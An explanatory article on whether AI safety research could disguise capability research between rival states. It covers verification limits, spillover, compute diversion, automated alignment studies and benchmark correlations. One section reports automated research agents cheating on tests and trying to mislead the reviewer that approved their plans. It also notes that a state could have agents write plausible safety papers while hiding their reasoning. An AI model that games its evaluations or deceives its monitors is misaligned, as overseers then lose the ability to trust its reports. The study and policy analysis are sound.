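# Safety research as possible cover for AI capability research

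## What does it mean for safety research to be a cover for capability research?

Companies and governments that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) do two broad kinds of research. Capability research is meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply. Safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Both need the same kind of computer chips, and outsiders depend heavily on a laboratory's own account of how it divides its effort. Safety research becomes a cover when a laboratory or a state knowingly labels capability research as safety research. This possibility matters most between rival states, because a government that believed a rival's false label and slowed its own capability research would fall behind.

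### The basic terms

Capability research includes finding a training method that makes a model better at mathematics, or reaching the same score with half the chips. Safety research is more varied. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four areas: assessing a system's risks, building the system so that people can trust it, controlling it once it is in use, and preparing society for failures and misuse. The best-known part is alignment, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes in *An Alien Mind* as getting an AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. Training a model to stop flattering its users is alignment research. Using a model to find and patch security holes in a power grid's software is defence against misuse. Safety and capability research are both defined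 by their purpose, which causes most of the difficulty in telling them apart.

Compute is the processing power of AI chips. Laboratories use it to train and run models and to test research ideas. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a common measure in its glossary, the number of floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic) used to train a model. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was when it was released in 2026.

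Automated AI research is AI research done largely by AI systems, from proposing ideas to running experiments. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) treats a laboratory as having automated most of its work if giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a small example. The company had nine copies of its Claude Opus 4.6 model work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it performs as well as it possibly could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in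 seven days. The Claude copies devised their own methods, ran the experiments, shared findings on a forum and reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But Anthropic had picked a problem with an unusually clear score, and the best method produced no statistically significant improvement on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4.

A later Anthropic experiment came closer to real use. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways to repair alignment failures in an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

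Finally, verification covers the methods one party uses to gain justified confidence that another is doing what it says. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) gives the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978.

### A government announces a 30 percent share

Suppose a government announces that 30 percent of its largest AI cluster, a mass of linked chips in one or more data centres, runs automated alignment research. Another 40 percent, it adds, goes to capability research, and the last 30 percent serves users. Pledges of this form have a precedent. OpenAI promised in 2023 to put 20 percent of the compute it had then secured into alignment over four years, as Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, recounts. A rival government now wants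 to know whether the announcement is true. It can find out a good deal without anyone's permission:

- It can estimate the number of chips. IFP, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, names satellite images, infrared sensing and intelligence on chip supply chains as ways to learn where a competitor keeps its compute.
- It can estimate how much electricity the site draws, and so roughly how large the cluster is. Finer readings may even separate the development of AI from its everyday use, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), though a rival would normally need a meter inside the building to get them.
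- It can follow the staff. Scher puts the number of people relevant to frontier AI development in the tens of thousands, few enough for an intelligence service to watch hiring and departures.
- It can read the programme's publications, which show that some alignment research took place. They do not show how much of the 30 percent it used.
- It can test any model that the government releases.

The rival cannot see the purpose of an experiment or how the results are used. Safety research and capability research both consist largely of training and testing models, so the rival cannot learn which kind is under way from a reading that only distinguishes training from customer service. Even complete records might not be enough. In the weak-to-strong experiment, an outsider with every log would have seen AI agents propose training methods, try them and keep the ones that raised a model's performance.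 Anthropic wanted to learn how to supervise smarter systems, but a team that only wanted stronger models could have run much the same loop. Anthropic also notes that progress on the problem might help it build more general automated researchers.

Small experiments are also hard to detect. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100s, which are standard Nvidia AI chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Many ideas that work in small tests fail at large scale, so a laboratory still needs big, and therefore visible, runs to confirm them. But the early steps of a capability programme could happen far from the announced cluster.

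Released models are also a poor guide to what a laboratory has. Companies run their newest models internally first, and IFP finds that US law does not require them to publish the gap between internal and released models or how they divide their compute among tasks. Clymer and colleagues noted that in April 2025 the AI institutes of the United States and Britain had no mechanism for assessing models in internal use. A foreign rival is in a worse position to assess those models than the institutes were.

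### Cover, spillover and diversion

The rival in this scenario has three different things to fear, and arguments about safety claims often run them together.

Safety research is a cover if the government runs capability research on the 30 percent of compute and calls it alignment. Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much this lie would speed up capability research. In the model's baseline, the speed of capability research grows with the square root of the compute behind it. Using 70 percent of the compute instead of the declared 40 percent would therefore make the research faster by a factor of $\sqrt{70/40} \approx 1.32$, or about a third, before counting any extra speed from using better models to do the research. The square root is an assumption rather than a measurement, and the gain would be larger if speed depended more heavily on compute.

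Spillover is a capability gain that sincere safety research produces as a by-product. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Pachocki calls this alignment method key to training the early AI assistants, and writes more generally that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has been "very intertwined with general AI progress". If each unit of alignment compute in the scenario advances capability a third as much as a unit of capability compute (an invented fraction), the honest government's 30 percent adds the equivalent of another 10 points of capability research. The same formula then gives $\sqrt{50/40} \approx 1.12$, so capability advances about 12 percent faster than the declared 40 percent would suggest, even though the government has not lied.

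Diversion is the later use of a sincere safety programme's staff, models or compute for capability research, as when the government changes its mind. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that a developer can easily reassign chips within days. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI placed extra security restrictions on its Astra model. Over the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models of that class fell by 59.2 percent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. OpenAI was moving work between models, not from safety to capability, so this was not itself diversion. Gan quotes Anthropic similarly describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool".

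Automation makes diversion easier still. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher", and an automated safety researcher can likewise do capability research. If a government moved several hundred human scientists from alignment to capability work, some might resign or talk to journalists, but if it gave several thousand AI agents new instructions, outsiders might see no sign of the change.

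Cover is the only one of the three that requires a lie, so evidence of good faith can settle only part of the rival's worry. Even if the rival knew that the government's intentions were honest, it would still face the spillover, and it would still have to consider what the next government might do with a large cluster full of capable automated researchers. A sincere programme can therefore alarm a rival into speeding up its own work, an example of the security dilemma in international relations. Mistaking spillover for cover can also be unfair to an honest laboratory. Spillover would produce capability gains from a safety programme anyway, so such gains are weak evidence of deceit.

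### Why the question became practical in 2026

The distinction between safety research and capability research mattered much less when people did nearly all of the work and few laboratory leaders wanted to slow down. Both conditions changed within months. By mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were putting in 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. Before June, their total effort had been less than the humans'. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. But OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance both deep learning and alignment. Its stated reasons include solving alignment and building defences against increasingly capable AI.

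The change in mood is clearest in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier AI companies that appeared on 28 July. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported the first signatures a day later, and the total rose to 1,386. Pachocki signed, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. The signatories warn that automated research could push capability beyond people's ability to understand or control it, while competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", so that society has the option to buy time, but they do not ask for an immediate slowdown. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist and a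 signatory, added that a bad implementation could make things worse.

The statement does not define pacing. IFP proposes moving resources away from the riskiest automated research, once it crosses an agreed threshold, and towards safety work or the wider use of existing AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants companies to improve capabilities more slowly and spend the time gained on alignment, with outside evaluators inside each company to check this. Amodei and others have since proposed legal speed limits. Any form of pacing requires somebody to be able to check that resources actually moved from capability research to safety research.

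The check is harder to apply to defensive work. Pachocki hopes for voluntary slowdowns, but he also writes that the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defensive systems against other AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this reasoning circular, and Pachocki himself warns against letting it become an excuse for recklessness. A government could sincerely adopt the same argument, and its rival would then see a safety programme that consists of building much smarter models as fast as possible.

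Pacing capability research would also give laboratories more reason to mislabel it as safety research. If an agreement capped capability research at a fixed share of a cluster and left safety research unlimited, a laboratory could get more chips for a capability experiment by calling it safety research.

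## Why do the two kinds of research look the same from outside?

Safety and capability research look alike partly because both consist largely of training and testing models on the same chips, and because their results overlap. A better training method, a better way to grade answers and a newly found software flaw are all useful whatever the researcher's purpose. But the overlap is much larger for some kinds of safety research than others.

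### Five kinds of safety research

Training on human preferences, the standard example of spillover, needs a language model, chips and a large set of comparisons between answers, and it produces a model that favours the preferred kind. A common version, direct preference optimisation, takes a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, and adjusts the model to lower this quantity:

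$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the original model gave to it. $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how closely the model in training must stay to the original. Training therefore makes the preferred answer $y_w$ more likely relative to the rejected answer $y_l$. If $y_w$ is honest and $y_l$ is flattering, the model becomes less sycophantic. If $y_w$ is a correct solution to a maths problem and $y_l$ is a wrong one, the same code makes the model better at maths. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, calls these methods "purpose-agnostic tools" for this reason.

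Scalable oversight means helping people judge work that they cannot check unaided. Weak-to-strong supervision, the problem that Anthropic gave to nine copies of Claude, is a small-scale version of it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, scored each method by the share of a performance gap that it recovered:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

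The ceiling is the strong student's performance after training on correct labels. The student had to judge which of two chat replies people preferred, whether a maths answer was right, or whether a piece of code worked. A model with a higher safety score was therefore better at judging chat, maths and code. Capability researchers also want such a model, because training by trial and reward needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones.

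Interpretability research studies a model's internal workings, so it needs full access to the model, including the numbers that pass through the network as it handles a prompt. Its products include explanations, probes (small programs that detect a concept in those numbers) and ways to steer the model by changing the numbers directly. These tools can also help train a model. In the weak-to-strong experiment, one Claude copy used a probe to find a pattern in the student's internal states that tracked whether an answer was correct. It then used the probe to decide which training examples to trust, and its full method scored 0.93.

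Dangerous-capability testing measures whether a model could, for example, help to build a weapon or carry out AI research alone. It needs the newest models, tasks written by experts and a serious attempt to get the best performance out of the model. It produces scores and a set of tasks that somebody could train a model on. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, built a test of whether AI agents can do post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. They hoped it would help people to track the automation of AI research and study its risks. In March 2026 the best agent scored 23.2 percent, compared with 51.1 percent for the versions trained by the models' own developers. By November the test had become a target for capability research. Other researchers had built several systems to raise the score, and *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports one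 that reached 39.0 percent. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) generates practice tasks of this type so that a model can learn the skill itself.

Searching for software flaws requires a model that is good at coding, the software to examine and enough chips for many attempts. Defenders and attackers both look for a place where the program mishandles its input, construct an input that triggers the fault, and confirm that the fault gives an intruder some control. Their work differs only after that, when a defender writes a patch and persuades users to install it, while an attacker turns the trigger into a reliable way of breaking in. A list of confirmed flaws is therefore as useful for attack as for defence. The WannaCry ransomware of May 2017 spread through a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had found and kept for its own operations. Microsoft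 had released a patch two months earlier, but many owners had not installed it. Published patches are good evidence that some of the work was defensive, but they don't prove that the finder reported every flaw.

The table adds two kinds of research that are easier to recognise. Its last column gives rough judgements, not measurements.

| Kind of research | What it consumes | What it produces | How the product could serve capability | How easily an outsider could tell it apart |
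|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | A model, comparisons of answers, training chips | A model that favours the preferred answers | The same method can reward correct maths or working code | Very hard |
| Scalable oversight | Weak and strong models, hard questions, training chips | Better judges of answers | The judge can supply rewards for capability training | Very hard |
| Interpretability | Full access to a model's internal states | Explanations, probes, steering methods | Probes can pick out better training data | Moderate; easier if nobody retrains the model |
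| Dangerous-capability testing | The newest models, expert tasks, tools | Scores, task sets, ways to get more from a model | Developers can train on similar tasks | Moderate; the test is recognisable, its later use is not |
| Search for software flaws | A strong coding model, target software, many attempts | Confirmed flaws and patches | The same flaws allow attacks | Very hard before patches appear, moderate afterwards |
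| Verification methods and shared protocols | Hardware, procedures, existing knowledge | Ways to check claims, written standards | Little direct use | **Easiest** |
| Theory | Human or AI reasoning, few training runs | Definitions, arguments, proofs | Some results could guide training | **Easy, if people do the work** |

### The automated research loop

Automation makes safety and capability research look more alike, because an AI agent can follow the same routine for either. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes a simple version of this routine. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported leaving a coding agent to improve the training of a small language model. Over two days it ran 700 experiments and found 20 helpful changes, which also sped up training of a somewhat larger model by 11 percent. The method needs a file the agent may edit, a score it can test objectively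 and a time limit for each experiment. Karpathy wrote that a swarm of agents could improve "any metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate".

More elaborate systems go through these steps:

1. Agents read published papers and notes on earlier attempts.
2. An agent proposes a training method and writes the code for it.
3. The code trains a model within a fixed compute budget.
4. A separate program scores the trained model.
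5. The agents record what helped, and the loop starts again.

*TrainExplorer* expresses the aim of the loop in one line:

$$s^* = \arg\max_{s} \mathcal{E}(\theta_s)$$

$s$ is a training recipe, $\theta_s$ is the model that the recipe produces, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the scoring program. The agents look for the recipe $s^*$ whose model scores highest. This is capability research if $\mathcal{E}$ counts correct answers to maths problems, and alignment research if it counts honest answers given under pressure. The choice of score also affects which papers the agents read and what data they build, but the steps stay the same.

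The system in *TrainExplorer*, from researchers at Alibaba and several Beijing institutions, uses the loop to improve a model's capabilities. It draws on a library of more than 300 papers. One agent proposes a change to the training recipe, another writes and runs the code, and a third works out why the score rose or fell. The agents change only one component at a time to isolate its effect. They have ten hours on a single chip to improve a small open model at one task, such as maths, coding or health advice.

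### The 2026 study of automated alignment researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used the same kind of loop for safety in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures that existing tests could measure. Four concern honesty: deception (stating something the model knows to be false), sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief), hallucination (making claims a given source does not support) and concealing uncertainty. Two involve attacks on the model. In a jailbreak, a user disguises a harmful request so that the model complies, and in a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in data the model processes. The other four are power seeking, privacy violation, social bias and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wanted).

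For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Before each experiment, a copy wrote a short paper describing its method, and a monitoring model read the code to check that it used neither test data nor answers from a stronger model. The code then trained a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip. A separate program scored the result, and the copies compared their findings on a shared forum and leaderboard.

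The score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closed. For each test $b$ it was

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

where the baseline is the untrained model's score. The researchers combined three to five tests with a geometric mean. With two tests, for instance, closing 80 percent of one gap and 20 percent of the other would give $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2} = 0.4$, and making no progress on one of them would give zero. This rule discouraged narrow fixes. When the researchers scored a team on a single prompt-injection test, its best method closed 70.9 percent of that gap. On two related tests that the team had never seen, it closed 2.0 percent and minus 11.9 percent.

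The agents proposed 1,601 methods. Training each one for the full half-hour would have taken about 800 chip-hours, or just over four days on eight chips. A cluster that small could escape a rival's notice. The agents cost about $4 an hour each to run, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers in the study.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly held up under Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour in another.

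The human comparison involved 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the AI result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On deception, the best human and AI ideas had the same core idea of training the model towards its own honest answers, so that pressure no longer changes what it says. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

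The results on general capability were less reassuring than Anthropic's summary, which describes fixes "without degrading capabilities". The study rejected a method if the trained model did clearly worse on any of three tests, which covered general knowledge, school maths and following precise instructions. Knowledge scores held steady or improved for eight of the ten winning methods, and maths scores did for seven. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Because the samples were small, a method usually failed only if a score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points. Passing therefore ruled out a large loss of capability but didn't show that capability was unchanged.

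In two larger runs, agents tried to repair ten safety problems at once in open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each run used twelve agents with eight H100 chips apiece for a week. Both models improved on all ten problems. In the 32-billion run, the highest-scoring attempt reached 48.0 out of 100, but the rules excluded it because it made the model refuse more harmless requests. The best attempt that passed every check scored 21.6. The same study includes the experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early Claude Opus 4.8, where the winning recipe used only about 2,400 training examples.

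These results cover failures that people already know how to measure. The researchers did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and the three capability tests could miss losses in other capabilities. They expect slower progress on failures that appear only when a model works on its own for days, because each experiment would take much longer.

### What logs, code and chip use would each reveal

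The safety study and *TrainExplorer* are similar enough to show why a rival would struggle to tell the two kinds of research apart. Both systems searched the literature, trained small open models on one chip at a time and built on the methods that scored best. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research in the safety study, and *TrainExplorer* reports that the same model scored 32.9 percent as a capability researcher on PostTrainBench. The safety study and PostTrainBench also share a test, a set of school maths problems called GSM8K. In PostTrainBench the aim is to raise the GSM8K score, while agents in the safety study only had to avoid lowering it too far. A rival who learned that a laboratory ran GSM8K after every training session could not tell from this which kind of research it was doing.

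Records of chip use would reveal the least. They might show hundreds of short training sessions, each followed by a test. Session length depends on the budget the organisers set, and a capability team could choose half an hour as easily as a safety team. The two week-long runs would be easier to notice, but a record of 96 busy chips would not show whether the agents were reducing deception or improving the models' coding.

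Code would reveal more, especially through the names of its tests and the way it builds training data. A program that scores a model on resisting jailbreaks was probably written for safety. But much of the other code is general-purpose. In the safety study, 63 percent of the methods included a component to preserve the model's existing abilities, which is useful in almost any training. The general-purpose parts can also contribute the most to the result. With ordinary training on example answers, the best sycophancy method closed only 4.5 percent of the gap. Adding self-distillation, in which a model learns from a frozen copy of itself, raised this to 18.7 percent, and lifting all restrictions on method raised it to 26.4 percent. A capability team could also use self-distillation. Since Chen and colleagues have released their code, a government could show it to a rival, or even run it for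 a while, while using most of its chips for something else.

Logs are the most informative of the three records. In the safety study they include the short papers, which name the failure and explain why a method should reduce it. A rival with genuine and complete logs could identify most of these experiments as safety research, although some entries would look odd. During the sycophancy work, for example, one agent added notes on how to teach a model new behaviour without making it forget old skills, which capability researchers also want to do.

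It is harder to know whether the logs can be trusted. The researchers found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in eight of these the agent tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plan. One agent wanted to build training data resembling the sycophancy test and wrote, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". Nobody had told these agents to hide anything, and the monitors caught them partly because their private reasoning revealed what they were doing. A state that wanted a cover could order its agents to write plausible safety papers and could withhold their reasoning. Comparing logs, code and chip records would make this deception harder, but an outside rival would rarely have even one of them in full.

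### Safety research that is easier to recognise

Some safety research does look different from outside. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, and usually aims for good average performance. Safety research has to show what a system cannot be made to do, even by somebody trying hard, so the 0.1 percent of cases that fail can matter more than the rest. A safety programme should therefore spend much of its effort provoking rare failures. It may also accept losses in performance that a capability team would not. A team trying to build a more useful model would consider a ten-point drop in instruction-following a poor result, yet the safety study accepted several methods that caused one. These differences are only a partial guide, since companies also want products that withstand attack.

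Verification research is probably the easiest kind to recognise. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) argues that a method for proving how much compute a training run used is unlikely to advance frontier capability, because it confirms a claim about a system without improving the system. The paper takes a similar view of shared protocols, such as common rules for reporting accidents, which mostly record what people already know. It is more cautious about general software for safety research, because capability researchers could use the same software with little change. Some audits are also recognisable, because an auditor who questions a finished model and publishes the failures doesn't need to train anything, although the developer may later use the findings to improve the product.

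People can do some theoretical work without any AI chips, such as defining what it would mean for a model to be honest or proving that a training method has a certain weakness. Much of this work also lacks the clear score that the automated loop depends on. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automating alignment research could produce "catastrophically misleading safety cases", arguments that wrongly persuade people a system is safe, even if the AI agents are not trying to sabotage the work. If laboratories take this warning seriously, people will stay closely involved in theory for longer, and outsiders will have arguments to read and researchers to question. If an AI system produced the theory, this sign would be weaker, because the laboratory would again need a frontier model and the chips to run it.

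Working on old or small models is weaker evidence of a safety purpose than it first appears, because the methods might advance the frontier even if improving those models does not. Karpathy's agent and the PostTrainBench agents also work on small models, since small experiments need little compute. The safety study trained models of at most 7 billion parameters in its main runs, but it relied on Claude Opus 4.8 to do the research. A small-scale project is therefore more convincing if it doesn't need a frontier model, either to study or to carry out the research.

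Such projects also need little compute. The government in the earlier example could credibly claim that its theory, audits and experiments on old models were safety research, but this work would not need 30 percent of its largest cluster.

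## How much does safety research in fact advance capability?

Some safety research has clearly advanced capability, while some seems to have added almost nothing. Nobody has measured the overall effect. The example with the longest record is training on human preferences, which began partly as alignment research and later helped turn language models into popular products.

### From alignment method to chatbot

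Paul Christiano, who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI from 2017, saw it as the simplest plausible first step in alignment. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) suggested that human judgements were affordable, though many researchers at the time thought they would cost too much. In the paper, 5,000 judgements took about five hours of human work, worth roughly $36 at the US minimum wage.

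OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), people preferred the answers of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people chose the preference-trained one 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent if GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of the task.

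Preference training made models more usewithout making them much better at exams. GPT-4 averaged 73.7 percent on multiple-choice exam questions before this training and 74.0 percent afterwards, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Some individual scores changed more, with GPT-4 gaining 10 points on the maths part of a US test for postgraduate applicants and losing about 5 on the SAT maths test for school leavers. The training advanced capability mainly by making existing abilities easier to use, which can be worth a great deal commercially.

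Reinforcement learning can also add ability, at least when it rewards correct answers. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), such training on maths raised both a model's first-attempt score and the share of problems it solved in at least one of 32 attempts. The second gain suggests that the model learned to solve new problems rather than just giving its best answer more often. Its scores on six tests outside maths hardly changed. Given the maths gains, GPT-4's flat exam average is a poor guide to what a capability team could do with similar tools.

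### Did preference training hasten the race?

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained on human preferences, in November 2022. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, argued soon afterwards that preference training was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The training gave developers finer control over what a chatbot said, which removed an obstacle that had ruined earlier products. ChatGPT's success set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Habryka estimated that this brought around $10 billion of extra investment into AI, and guessed that it had brought powerful AI about 8 to 16 weeks closer.

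Christiano gave more of the credit to ChatGPT's free, convenient chat window and stronger underlying model. He thought that training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted preference training anyway once it mattered to their profits. He guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, and that all of his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had advanced it by perhaps a few days.

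Christiano also defended the research on its merits, arguing that researchers could hardly study the failures of human feedback before somebody had made it work, and that more ambitious forms of oversight use the same components. He added that holding the method back might have led people to underestimate AI for longer and made the later change more abrupt. But he conceded that the more ambitious methods needed models about 100 times larger than expected, so safety researchers could have waited for others to develop preference training.

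The two sides disagree mostly about what would have happened without the safety research. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, which was hostile to some users and reportedly had not received the same preference training. Another participant replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. No experiment could settle this now, and both sides' estimates in weeks are guesses.

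Christiano expected accidental capability gains from safety research to be small, partly because safety researchers were a small fraction of the field. That argument would be much weaker for the government that gives 30 percent of its largest cluster to alignment, because thousands of automated researchers using a large share of a country's best chips would not be a small fraction.

### The "Safetywashing" study

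Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made the first broad attempt to measure how closely safety scores follow capability. They began with 12 capability benchmarks (standard tests of things like maths, general knowledge and common sense) and ran them on 26 chat models and 27 base models, which have not yet had training as assistants. They rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread, and put the results in a table $B$ with one row per model and one column per benchmark. A standard technique called principal component analysis then found the weighted mix of benchmarks on which the models differed most. With these weights written as $PC_1$, the score for model $i$ is

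$$\text{capability score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

This single number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the chat models' benchmark scores, because a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, scored 4.85, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

The researchers then ranked the chat models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they have no consistent relationship, and −1 means they are in opposite order. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low.

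| Safety property | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Knowledge of moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Giving answers people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
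| Resisting jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | Sycophancy test | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Throughout the table, a higher score means a safer model. About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied closely tracked capability. More capable models knew more about ethics, for example, but were also more sycophantic. Scores on tests of what a model knows tended to rise with capability, while scores on tests of how it behaves often did not. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on that rule without measuring.

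Even the choice of formula could change the result. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it claims to be 70 percent sure. One common measure, the Brier score, combines two things:

$$\text{Brier score} = E\left[(p_c - c)^2\right] + E\left[p_c(1 - p_c)\right]$$

Here $c$ is the model's stated confidence, $p_c$ is how often it is right at that confidence, and $E$ means the average over its answers. A lower Brier score is better. The first term measures calibration, but the second shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A model that always claims 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that does the same at 90 percent. The first term is zero for both, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. Across the chat models, performance on the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with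 0.20 for a measure based on the first term alone.

The study uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress. This is broader than cover because it includes honest mistakes. For instance, people may assume that any work from a well-known safety team is safety research, and applicants may describe ordinary capability work in terms that appeal to a safety funder.

### What the correlations cannot show

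The study compared finished models and found that more capable ones usually did better on TruthfulQA. It did not show that research on truthfulness made models more capable. A team could improve a model's Brier score by correcting its stated confidence, without teaching it anything new. A project could also add capability while working on a safety property that correlates only weakly with capability. The study left out interpretability because interpretability had no established benchmarks, so it doesn't estimate how much probes that help select training data add to capability.

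Capability and safety can also rise together without either causing the other, because newer models tend to be more capable and their developers have usually had more safety methods to draw on. A reader raised this objection to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the study by members of its team, and added that someone could lower a correlation by including more models with safety training. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations depend on the choice of models and do not show causation, but defended them as a starting point for finding problems that greater capability will not solve.

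*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) shows that correcting for average differences between models and between languages can greatly weaken such a correlation. In its tests of ten frontier models in ten languages, general knowledge had a correlation of 0.84 with cultural sensitivity and −0.47 with the success rate of attacks. After the correction, the correlations were 0.23 and −0.03.

To measure spillover directly, researchers must change one thing at a time. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, recommended testing each safety method for its effect on both its safety goal and general capability. One such test compares GPT-4's exam scores before and after preference training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports another, in which researchers added synthetic text to a model's early training to improve its later behaviour and found only a marginal effect on general capability.

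Researchers often make these comparisons to check for a "safety tax", the capability that a model loses when it becomes safer. A rival would worry about the opposite result, a gain in capability. *Alignment Pretraining* points out that developers are more likely to adopt a method with a low tax. They have even more reason to adopt one that improves the product, so the most widely used safety methods may advance capability more than the average method in a research paper.

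### Later studies

Work since 2024 supports the finding that more capable models are not safer in every respect. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy. They put each model in a situation that rewarded a false statement, such as writing publicity for a client, and then asked it about the same fact in neutral terms to establish what it believed. They counted the first statement as a lie if it contradicted the model's belief, whether or not the belief was correct. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

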